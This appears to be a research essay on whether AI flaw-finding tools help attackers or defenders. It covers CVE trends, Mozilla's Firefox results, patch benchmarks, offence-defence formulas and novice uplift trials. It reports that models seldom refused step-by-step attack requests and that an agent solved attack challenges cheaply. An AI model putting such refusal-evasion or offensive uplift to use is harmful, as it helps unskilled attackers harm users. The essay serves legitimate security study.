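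Those weeks of work also make the precedent less reassuring. Fuzzing a complicated program took specialist effort, which kept most beginners out, and using a chatbot takes much less. The history of fuzzing is good evidence that well-run projects will adopt a tool they share with attackers, but it is little evidence of what happens when the attackers include people who could never have set up a fuzzer.

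### What owners have found so far

Public records suggest that owners are using the new tools. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and programmes that pay for reports, grew by a factor of only 1.6.

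Before 2026, third parties' records had been growing faster than vendors' records. Vendors always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

That is plausible, but the records are only weak evidence for it, because whoever issues a record may not have found the flaw. For example, Microsoft issues the record when an outsider reports a flaw in Windows. Outsiders clearly contributed to the rise, since most of the finder credits in 2026 went to people with no earlier credit. Only 2,290 of the records from those ten months name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025, though both figures are undercounts.

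Counts of records can also hide an owner's work. Mozilla grouped 316 flaws that it had found itself under just three CVE records.

The flaws on record are also more severe than before. Issuers rated 56% of the records from July to October 2026 critical or high, up from 46% in 2025. But the share was already rising. Among organisations that issued records in 2025, it was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. Records that credit an AI system were about as severe as others from the same issuers, so AI may not have caused the jump.

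The age of the flaws is better evidence for the optimists. Between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Any skilled attacker could have found and used these flaws during that decade, so fixing them removes a danger that predates the models. But most of the increase matched the general rise in vulnerability records, and old flaws' share of the records with a known age grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of those in other software.

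Through 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those, and Mozilla fixed them all in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41 of the April flaws. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other models, and a third by fuzzing and other older methods.

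Mozilla had earlier tried models such as GPT-4 for this work but got too many false alarms. The new system gave an agent a file, told it that the file contained a flaw, and asked it to find the flaw and write a test that triggered it. The agent could run its own tests and discard any suspected flaw it couldn't reproduce. The flaws it found included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

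The agents repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox using a method that had worked for human researchers in the past. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block that whole class of attacks. Mozilla's engineers found seeing those attempts fail more rewarding than fixing more bugs.

A single high-severity flaw is seldom enough to take over Firefox, so the 180 found were not 180 ways into people's computers. Mozilla is also close to the best case for a software owner. It had specialists, years of testing equipment to build on, and early access to a model that Anthropic had restricted, and it still needed code from more than 100 people to get the fixes out. Its results show how much an owner with these resources can gain, but they are weak evidence about a programmer with no security training who maintains a plugin alone.

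### How well models repair flaws

The lone programmer will probably want the model to write the patch as well, and early results were encouraging. BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid finders between $10 and $30,485. The agents received a report of each flaw and had to exploit or patch it. OpenAI's Codex patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents were about equally good at both, patching 45% to 60%.

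These figures appear to favour defence, but patches are harder to grade than exploits. Running an exploit shows whether it works. A patch that stops the exploit used to test it may still leave the flaw open to other exploits, or may work only by breaking the feature.

In a newer, stricter test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source programs to make 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness. AI agents got the code and a description of the threats, but no hint of what was wrong, where, or how many places needed fixing. A patch passed only if it blocked the exploits and the program's normal functions still worked. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four tries. The lower figure is the better guide for a program's owner, because the higher one is useful only to someone who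 can tell which of the four patches is right.

Cost is unlikely to deter many owners. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% of attempts at about four cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 per attempt for Opus 5.5. The three leading agents solved 226 of the 250 tasks between them, while the best one alone solved 198, so an owner may do better with several models than with one.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) examines whether AI-written patches do what the software's developers intended. It tests patches for 112 real bugs from 84 projects against the tests the developers wrote alongside their own fixes. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known exploit in 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 61%. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, the figures were 78% and 44%.

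| Test | What the agent received | What a patch had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A report of the flaw | Stop the known exploit without breaking the software | 90% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | The code and likely threats, but not the flaw | Stop all the exploits without breaking the software | 67% |
| Le and colleagues | A description of the flaw | Pass the developers' own tests | 61% |

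A patch that fails the developers' tests doesn't always leave users open to attack. One of the bugs made PHP crash when a program requested a range of values with the wrong kind of input. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting every doubtful input, including some that PHP is meant to accept. Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for this example, where users would lose a convenience but be safe from the crash. The maintainers would still have good reason to reject the patch, and somebody would have to write another.

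The models' errors often come from missing information about what the owner wants. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examines flaws that let users see or do things they shouldn't. The models' main difficulty was working out who should be allowed to do what and enforcing it in a way that suited the project, more than finding a plausible place for the repair. An owner can supply in one sentence the rule that an outsider sending in a patch has to guess.

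Results from actual use are better than the test scores but harder to interpret. Lbath and colleagues report that people had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's system for finding and fixing flaws, and that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from another programme. But people withdraw a fix when it causes problems they can see, and a fix that simply leaves the flaw open causes none until someone attacks.

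A second model can check the first one's patch. In one test on publicly known flaws, a model's verdicts matched a careful human reader's 85% of the time. Such a check would catch many bad patches, but it isn't good enough to replace the human reader.

### When people accept the patches

The tests of agents leave out the person who decides whether to use the patch. Biolo and colleagues designed an experiment to see whether AI makes ordinary developers produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. They expected it would, but so far they have reported only a pilot with eight PhD students with basic to intermediate Python skills.

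Each student tried to repair four flawed programs taken from real projects, two by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They had 20 minutes for each program and had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Hidden tests then checked each repair against variations on the original exploit.

| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Working and secure repairs | 7 | 8 |
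| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The pilot found no sign that the model made repairs less secure. With so few attempts, the differences could easily be chance, and the difference in fake fixes was not statistically significant. The way the students worked should still worry an optimist, because they knew little about the kinds of flaw involved and trusted the model's output without checking it much. The main experiment, planned for 60 freelance developers, should show whether that trust does harm.

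Biolo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend an insecure method to 76 people. Warnings did not eliminate the participants' over-reliance on it.

Reviewers can also distrust AI for poor reasons. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the patch labeled as human, and a few admitted that they did so because of the label.

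Besides correctness, the participants favoured patches that came with a clear explanation of the repair, kept the software's functions and looked easy to install. All the patches had already passed the relevant tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether these preferences lead people to choose safer patches. Preferring clear explanations might be risky, since a model can explain a bad patch as clearly as a good one.

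### Where the owner's advantages run out

Even if owners find and repair far more flaws than before, there may not be fewer left. Records of known flaws do not show how many others remain. Aas guesses that projects with the means and the motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, but new code brings new flaws, and so do some repairs. Mozilla believes that its defects are finite and that it can eventually find them all, but it concedes that code written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand. The number of flaws might then grow as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

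An owner can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the true number remaining will be higher. Very few owners publish such estimates, so we can't tell from the rise in CVE records whether software is getting safer.

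The advantages also depend on the owner actively maintaining the software. Aas expects nearly all software to become trivial to attack if its developers lack the means or motivation to search it thoroughly with AI. Some can't pay for the models or spare the developer time. Others could fix their own code but not the outside components it relies on, or can't get updates to users quickly. Some maintainers don't want to use AI at all.

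Attackers can compare a program's patched version with the old one to see what changed, even when the source code is secret, and AI models make that comparison faster. A patch can therefore help attackers target users who don't install it. Aas advises owners to look for similar flaws elsewhere in their code before they release a fix, because attackers will look for them as soon as it is out.

Many people who review code don't own it. A hospital's technician might use a model to find a flaw in a scanner's software, but only the manufacturer can repair it. Only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent to maintainers in bulk have led to fixes. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the technician can disconnect the machine or accept the risk. Otto excluded abandoned programs from his search because finding a flaw in one would help nobody, but an attacker has no such reason to avoid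 them.

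## The case that danger comes first and safety later

AI tools that find software flaws may make people less safe at first and safer later, in which case pessimists and optimists are each right about a different period. While attackers and defenders can each find only a few of a program's flaws, they mostly find different ones, so defenders fix few of the flaws that attackers discover. Better tools during this period give attackers more flaws to exploit. But a program has a limited number of flaws, and once defenders can find almost all of them, attackers have few left to exploit.

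### When reporting a flaw does harm

The argument that a dangerous period comes first is older than language models. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Rescorla doubted that well-meaning people do much good by searching for flaws. He considered someone who is the first to discover a flaw in widely used software and must decide whether to report it.

If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and use it against everyone who hasn't updated. Call the harm from these attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no harm at all. If an attacker does find it, he and his associates exploit it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv. Eventually a victim notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the public attacks follow anyway. With p as the chance that an attacker rediscovers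 the flaw, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public attacks, reporting reduces harm only when p is above 80%. Rescorla thought the private phase was usually short, because an attacker who uses a secret flaw widely will eventually hit a system whose owner is watching. He cited an estimate of about a month.

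Rescorla made several assumptions that favour reporting, and reporting still came out badly. Even if someone eventually rediscovers every flaw, most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, which economists account for with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year and the pace of discovery in Rescorla's data, reporting breaks even only if a flaw that an attacker finds first does about 12% more damage in total than one that a researcher reports. At a rate of 12%, it would have to do about 52% more.

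By this reasoning, the WPIDE report may have done harm even though the reporter behaved responsibly, unless an attacker would have found the same flaw. A beginner who uses a chatbot to report a hundred flaws could do a hundred times as much harm.

But Rescorla's conclusion depends on slow patching, as he acknowledged. If most users update overnight, C_pub is small and reporting looks much better. He also excluded flaws that attackers are already exploiting, where reporting helps immediately. He was arguing against routinely publishing familiar kinds of flaw, and thought that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

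### How often two people find the same flaw

The best-known estimate of rediscovery, 5.7% a year, comes from a study by the think tank RAND of a private collection of zero-days. CyberScoop reports RAND's finding that others had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. To justify a report, private exploitation would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as the public attacks if the chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, but only one and a half times as much if it is 40%. The case for repairing a program therefore gets stronger the longer people keep using it.

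RAND's figures are probably too low for this purpose. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 talk on the study, defines a collision as a flaw that somebody else independently discovered and disclosed, so the study doesn't count flaws that a second attacker finds and keeps secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection was small and may have been unusual. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) also warns against simply carrying the rate over from one period to another. A steady 5.7% a year would reach 56% after 14 years, well above the 40% that RAND observed.

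Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found much more overlap by a different method. He looked at whom Microsoft credited in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. All of them reported the flaw before Microsoft released the patch, which Ozment says usually took less than three months. The 7.7% figure is almost nine times RAND's 90-day rate, although the periods don't match exactly, since three of the 14 patches took more than a year. Ozment thinks he undercounted, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw it already knew about.

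He suggests several reasons why people working separately find the same flaws. They use similar tools, they concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and when somebody describes a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples. These reasons should apply more strongly to people who put similar questions to the same few language models. A critic had made a similar objection on a mailing list, saying that in his experience different people's finds were closely related. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study.

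Both estimates predate language models, and rediscovery is probably more common now, as the three separate reports of October's PHP flaw suggest. Lbath and colleagues note that Linux kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. If p were 90%, a report would reduce harm as long as private exploitation did more than a ninth as much damage as the public attacks. So if AI makes rediscovery likely, it weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone.

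### Where the turning point comes

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) combines the early danger and the later safety in a single formula. The paper illustrates this with a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

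For software, suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker spends effort A on finding them and the defenders spend effort D, with one unit of effort producing one find on average. Both search at random. The attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defenders have missed any particular one is (N − D)/N. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is therefore

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

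where "min" takes the smaller of two numbers, so that nobody finds more flaws than there are. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Attacker's zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If each side finds x of N flaws, one more unit of effort on both sides changes the attacker's total by about 1 − 2x/N. With 100 flaws, that is +0.8 when each side finds 10, zero at 50, and −0.8 at 90. Improvements therefore hurt users until each side finds half the flaws, and help them after that.

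After the turning point, users remain less safe than they were at the start until each side finds 90 flaws. When each side finds 75, every further gain helps, but the attacker still has about 19 zero-days, twice as many as when each side found 10.

Better tools can increase or reduce the danger depending on who uses them, and the two sides may not improve together. If the attacker goes from 10 finds to 50 while the defenders stay at 10, his zero-days rise from 9 to 45. If the defenders go from 10 to 50 while the attacker stays at 10, his zero-days fall from 9 to 5.

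Estimates of rediscovery give a rough idea of where real software lies on this curve. In the formula, the chance that defenders have also found one of the attacker's flaws is D/N, the share of all flaws that defenders have found. Rates of 6% to 8% suggest that defenders in the early 2000s were finding only a small share of the flaws, so gains would have helped attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree with Rescorla about this stage but not about what follows it. Defenders may be much further along today. The best set-up that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested found 60.4% of the flaws confirmed across all their runs combined, which would be past the turning point if there were no other flaws. But there probably were others, and few maintainers use the best set-up.

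### Many attackers instead of one

The formula describes a single attacker, but help for non-experts could produce many. Allowing for this takes a further step that Garfinkel and Dafoe don't take in the paper. Suppose k attackers search independently and each finds a of the N flaws. One attacker misses a given flaw with probability 1 − a/N, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − a/N)ᵏ. The number of flaws that at least one attacker has found and the defenders have missed is then

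(N − D) × (1 − (1 − a/N)ᵏ).

If ten attackers each find 10 of a program's 100 flaws, they have 58.6 zero-days between them when the defenders have found 10 flaws, and 6.5 when the defenders have found 90. A single attacker would have 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Novices are therefore a much bigger problem for a program that nobody has searched properly.

If the defenders and all the attackers improve together, the results look like this:

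| Flaws each party finds | Zero-days, one attacker | Zero-days, ten independent attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 58.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 71.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With ten attackers the danger is much greater, but it peaks earlier, when each party finds about 21 flaws. By then the attackers collectively know most of the flaws the defenders have missed. As both sides improve further, the attackers gain few new flaws and lose the use of those the defenders find. A crowd of novices would therefore make the early period worse, but the danger would start to fall before defenders had found half the flaws.

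Real novices won't search independently. If all ten use the same model and find the same 10 flaws, k drops out of the formula and they have 9 zero-days in total instead of 58.6. The number of novices still affects the harm, because ten people with the same 9 flaws can attack more victims than one person can, but defenders have far fewer flaws to repair.

Defenders gain even more if they use that model too. In the extreme case, they find the same 10 flaws as the attackers, who then have nothing to exploit, although 90 flaws remain in the program. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might increase this overlap, and they show that it favours defence. But attackers can try to avoid it. Chauvin notes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that they already concentrate on parts of programs that they know nobody fuzzes. They could also choose a model that maintainers seldom use. Maintainers who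 never run a model don't benefit from the overlap.

### Two forecasts

Chauvin, who has assessed Claude Mythos Preview with the research group Epoch AI, expects AI vulnerability discovery to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Finding flaws used to take so much labour that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the code, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Unlike fuzzing, a language model can search almost any code with little preparation, so defenders can sample densely for the first time.

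Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Much of Mythos Preview's success came from looking at code that nobody had searched before. Severe flaws also tend to be easy to spot for someone reading the right code, even when they are hard to exploit. Exceptions include flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and possibly weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols.

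Chauvin presents this as a best guess. It is plausible, but nobody can check it without knowing how many flaws the search missed, and it covers only the code that Mythos Preview's users chose to review. In the formula, 75% is past the turning point, but attackers with an equally good tool would still have about 19 zero-days for every 100 flaws.

The early danger comes from software people already run, because every patch for an old flaw exposes anyone who doesn't install it. Chauvin thinks lack of time has been holding attackers back. In 2025 the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws grew by around 240, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical. If AI writes the exploits, attackers could use many more of these flaws. Defenders also benefit from automatic exploits, because a working demonstration shows a maintainer how serious a flaw is and saves much of the time needed to check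 the report.

Chauvin is optimistic about the long run only with regard to undiscovered flaws. An attacker still has to get into a live network and find something worth stealing, and AI agents are getting better at this too. Chauvin thinks such intrusions could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and may remain a problem long after flaws become scarce.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defence to show how a contest can lack a turning point. Suppose an interceptor stops an incoming missile 80% of the time. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average, and with a hundred of each, twenty do. More spending on both sides always favours the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors. Attacks that rely on stolen passwords or on tricking employees may be more like this than like a search through a limited number of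 software flaws, because people can keep making new mistakes.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Bruce Schneier makes a more conditional forecast. He expects new software to favour defenders, because developers can use AI to search it for flaws before releasing it. He is less sure about software already in use. He thinks AI will soon be able to find flaws in finished products without their source code, which would help attackers. Defenders would benefit if AI learns to write secure code and reliable patches, and if customers install those patches faster. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't repair them, attackers will concentrate on it. Schneier is especially worried about internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, which often have no security team to update them and sometimes can't accept updates.

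Attackers also need less search effort per victim, because they can use one flaw against many victims, while defenders who don't share what they learn must each do their own search. Schneier thinks it would help defenders if people increasingly asked AI to write small programs for their own use. Attackers would seldom get a copy to study, and a flaw in one program wouldn't let attackers into thousands of others.

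He expects AI to eliminate the obvious flaws first. Those that remain will be harder to find and more valuable, and some attackers will use them sparingly so that nobody notices. That would probably be good for most people, but it might do little for a dissident or a defence company that a foreign intelligence service has targeted.

Schneier also warns that attackers might manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on, a danger the formula leaves out. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined how AI would change nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. An early peak in the number of zero-days therefore doesn't guarantee an early peak in harm.

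### When safety never arrives

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the period they describe. In practice developers add them all the time. Suppose they add 20 a year, and defenders remove a fixed share s of the open flaws each year. The number of open flaws settles where removals equal additions, at

20 / s.

If developers add 20 flaws a year to a program and defenders remove 10% of the open flaws each year, the number of open flaws settles at 200. If better tools raise the removal rate to 50%, it settles at 40. But if the same tools also help developers write four times as much code of the same quality, developers add 80 flaws a year and the number settles at 160, so most of the benefit is lost even though defenders remove flaws at five times the original rate.

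Repairs also add flaws. In one of the statistical models that Ozment fitted to the operating system OpenBSD, each repair introduced 0.15 new flaws on average. At that rate, 100 repairs create 15 flaws, and repairing those creates about two more. Defenders still reduce the total number of flaws, but more slowly than if repairs added none.

Developers can also introduce fewer flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They credit memory-safe programming languages, which rule out most such errors. This is the best evidence that software can become safer without anyone finding each flaw, but this approach applies mainly to new code.

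More capable models could also find flaws that earlier ones couldn't detect. Suppose attackers and defenders have each found 90 of a program's 100 detectable flaws, leaving attackers with 9 zero-days. A stronger model then makes another 100 detectable. When each side has found half of these, attackers have 25 more zero-days, for a total of 34. If severe flaws are mostly simple, as Chauvin believes, later models will reveal fewer new severe flaws, and later peaks in zero-days will be smaller. The combined effect of repeated releases also depends on how much time defenders get between them.

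The assumption that finding a flaw makes it harmless is the most doubtful. Somebody has to repair the flaw, and the user has to install the repair. Let f be the share of the defenders' finds for which both happen. With equal effort, the attacker's usable flaws are then

x × (1 − f × x/N),

and the turning point moves from N/2 to N/(2f). If 60% of the finds lead to an installed repair, the turning point comes when each side finds 83 of the 100 flaws. If the share is below half, it never comes. Every improvement in the tools then leaves the user with more usable flaws than before, even when both sides can find everything.

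Users who never install patches are even worse off, because they face all the flaws that attackers find as well as those that defenders publish. The table compares three kinds of user, again with 100 flaws. It assumes that defenders publish every flaw they repair, and that the flaws they find but don't repair stay secret.

| Flaws each side finds | All finds repaired, patches installed at once | A quarter of finds repaired, patches installed at once | All finds repaired, no patches installed |
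|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.8 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 43.8 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 69.8 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 | 100 |

Firefox users who let the browser update itself are close to the first kind of user, because Mozilla fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview found in it. The second kind may be common among users of volunteer projects that learn of their flaws from outsiders, because maintainers have fixed at most about a quarter of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk. Some of the unfixed reports may be trivial or wrong, and maintainers may get to others later, so these users may be better off than the table suggests. But their safety depends much more on maintainers acting on existing reports than on anyone finding more flaws.

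The third column restates Rescorla's argument. He was right about users who don't patch, and those users become more exposed as the tools improve.

### Are the flaws running out?

Safety can come later only if defenders can find a large share of the flaws, which is much easier if there aren't too many. If a program has 10,000 flaws and the attacker and defenders each find 100, the attacker keeps about 99 of his. If each side finds twice as many, he keeps about 196, so the defenders' work makes almost no difference to him. Signs that flaws are getting harder to find would suggest that fewer remain, which would support the view that the danger will pass.

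Rescorla tested whether searching uses up the supply of vulnerabilities, using 1,391 found between 1997 and 2002. If it did, discoveries in a given version of a program should have become rarer as that version aged. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the most optimistic reading of the full data, half the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. Severe flaws seemed, if anything, to run out more slowly than the rest.

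Ozment objected that the database behind these figures was incomplete and often had the wrong dates. He traced the flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 through the project's own records of changes to the code. In 30 months people had found 39 flaws in that version. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data, giving estimates of about 4 and about 11 flaws still to be found. The less certain estimate ranged as high as 18, which would mean people had found only two-thirds of the flaws.

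Two-thirds is still past the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, so OpenBSD is the best historical example of a program getting through the dangerous period, but it is a single, unusually security-conscious project. Ozment also accepted Rescorla's point that a model without a decline might fit the data equally well. Ozment and Stuart Schechter later studied more data and confirmed that OpenBSD's flaws were running out, but found that the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

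The public records for 2026 show no such decline across software as a whole. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new CVE records in January and 16,949 in October. The number of records that credit a language model grew almost ninefold a year between July 2025 and September 2026. In the code whose age they could establish, they saw no sign that old flaws were running out. Some maintainers and security specialists expect the surge to end once people have searched all the existing code, while others argue that fixing bugs one at a time won't solve the problem.

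A rising count of discovered flaws doesn't settle whether security is getting worse, because a thorough search of old code would also raise the count before it fell. For instance, one would expect the surge in severe flaws at least ten years old if people were finally clearing a backlog, but also if that backlog were enormous.

The count also depends on how many people are looking. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment could adjust for this, and it matters more now that beginners can take part. Among records that name a finder, Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many different finders in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier, but only 2.1 times as many records, so the average finder was credited on about a fifth fewer. The more likely explanation is that newcomers find fewer flaws than professionals do, though it could also be that flaws are getting harder to find. First-time finders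 received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. A fairer test would be to search the same program every few months with the same model and budget, fix the flaws found each time, and see whether the number of new finds falls.

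## How much help non-experts get

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps a beginner, because chance alone determines who gets the model. The growing number of credited finders and the WPIDE case don't show the size of that help.

### A trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues ran such a trial at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice systems. Half could use leading 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, a few of them in security.

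The researchers used three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

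Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because the chatbot gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but helped them less later. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither figure was statistically significant. If the chatbot helped some slow people finish who would otherwise have given up, the true gain in speed was larger.

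Refusals may have reduced the effect. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to send three or more follow-up messages. The trial tested chatbots with their safeguards on, so someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed might have gained more.

### What a null result can show

A trial can produce a statistically insignificant result even when AI helps. In a hypothetical trial, 30% of 40 novices finish a chain without AI and 48% of another 40 finish with it. The difference is 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39, so the result is consistent with no effect or a very large one. The researchers would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points.

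The harder chains have a different problem, which more participants would only partly solve. When a task is too hard for both groups, both score close to zero and a real improvement can disappear. Say that a chatbot raises a novice's chance of finishing from 0.1% to 1%. With 40 people in each group, the chance that nobody finishes in either is

0.999⁴⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 64%.

If a chatbot raised a non-expert's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, most trials like this would find no effect. But among 100,000 people who tried the same attack, the number who succeeded would rise from 100 to 1,000.

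A null result can still rule out a large effect. If none of 40 novices with a chatbot finishes, their true success rate is probably below about 7%, because at any higher rate at least one would very likely have succeeded. The RAND trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most novices to complete a difficult attack, but it provides little evidence about whether they enabled a few more to do so.

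The same difficulty arose in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with a language model, 5.2% (about four people) completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with only the internet.

Researchers can learn more from hard tasks by measuring partial progress. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* with eight simple attacks that an unskilled opportunist might try, each divided into steps. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, people who had code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than people who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so some benefit is likely, though it could be small.

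A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outdo a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which is about as precise as could be expected with only eight tasks.

Among people who tried tasks both with and without AI, the weaker ones improved most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided scores, the AI may not have caused all of this gain, because someone who does badly through bad luck will usually do better next time anyway.

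Che and colleagues also found that the models rarely refused when people made their requests one step at a time, even though they identified the danger when asked about it separately. Refusals slowed RAND's participants, but they probably don't explain why so few finished the harder chains.

### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published by RAND in June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running models available in April. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours, and most of them failed at the harder challenges even with a chatbot.

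The researchers used plain instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise stepped in only when a program hung. In the trial, hardly anyone without AI finished the harder chains, so a novice who can get the agent running would go from almost no chance of success to a very good one.

That estimate assumes that a novice would do what the researchers did. Sperisen and colleagues tested the agent and did not randomly assign people to use it. Some beginners may fail to install it, give up when it stalls, or not notice that it has stalled. These obstacles seem minor, and a chatbot can help with installation, but only a trial with novices would show how many people the obstacles stop.

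The practice systems were also easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them. A company's security staff might notice an intrusion and shut it down. Every practice system had a solution, whereas someone attacking a real company doesn't know whether there is a way in. The reported time and cost may be slightly too low, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

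Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Their conclusion mainly concerns known flaws. An agent can now write and run the exploits that unskilled attackers used to get from more skilled programmers.

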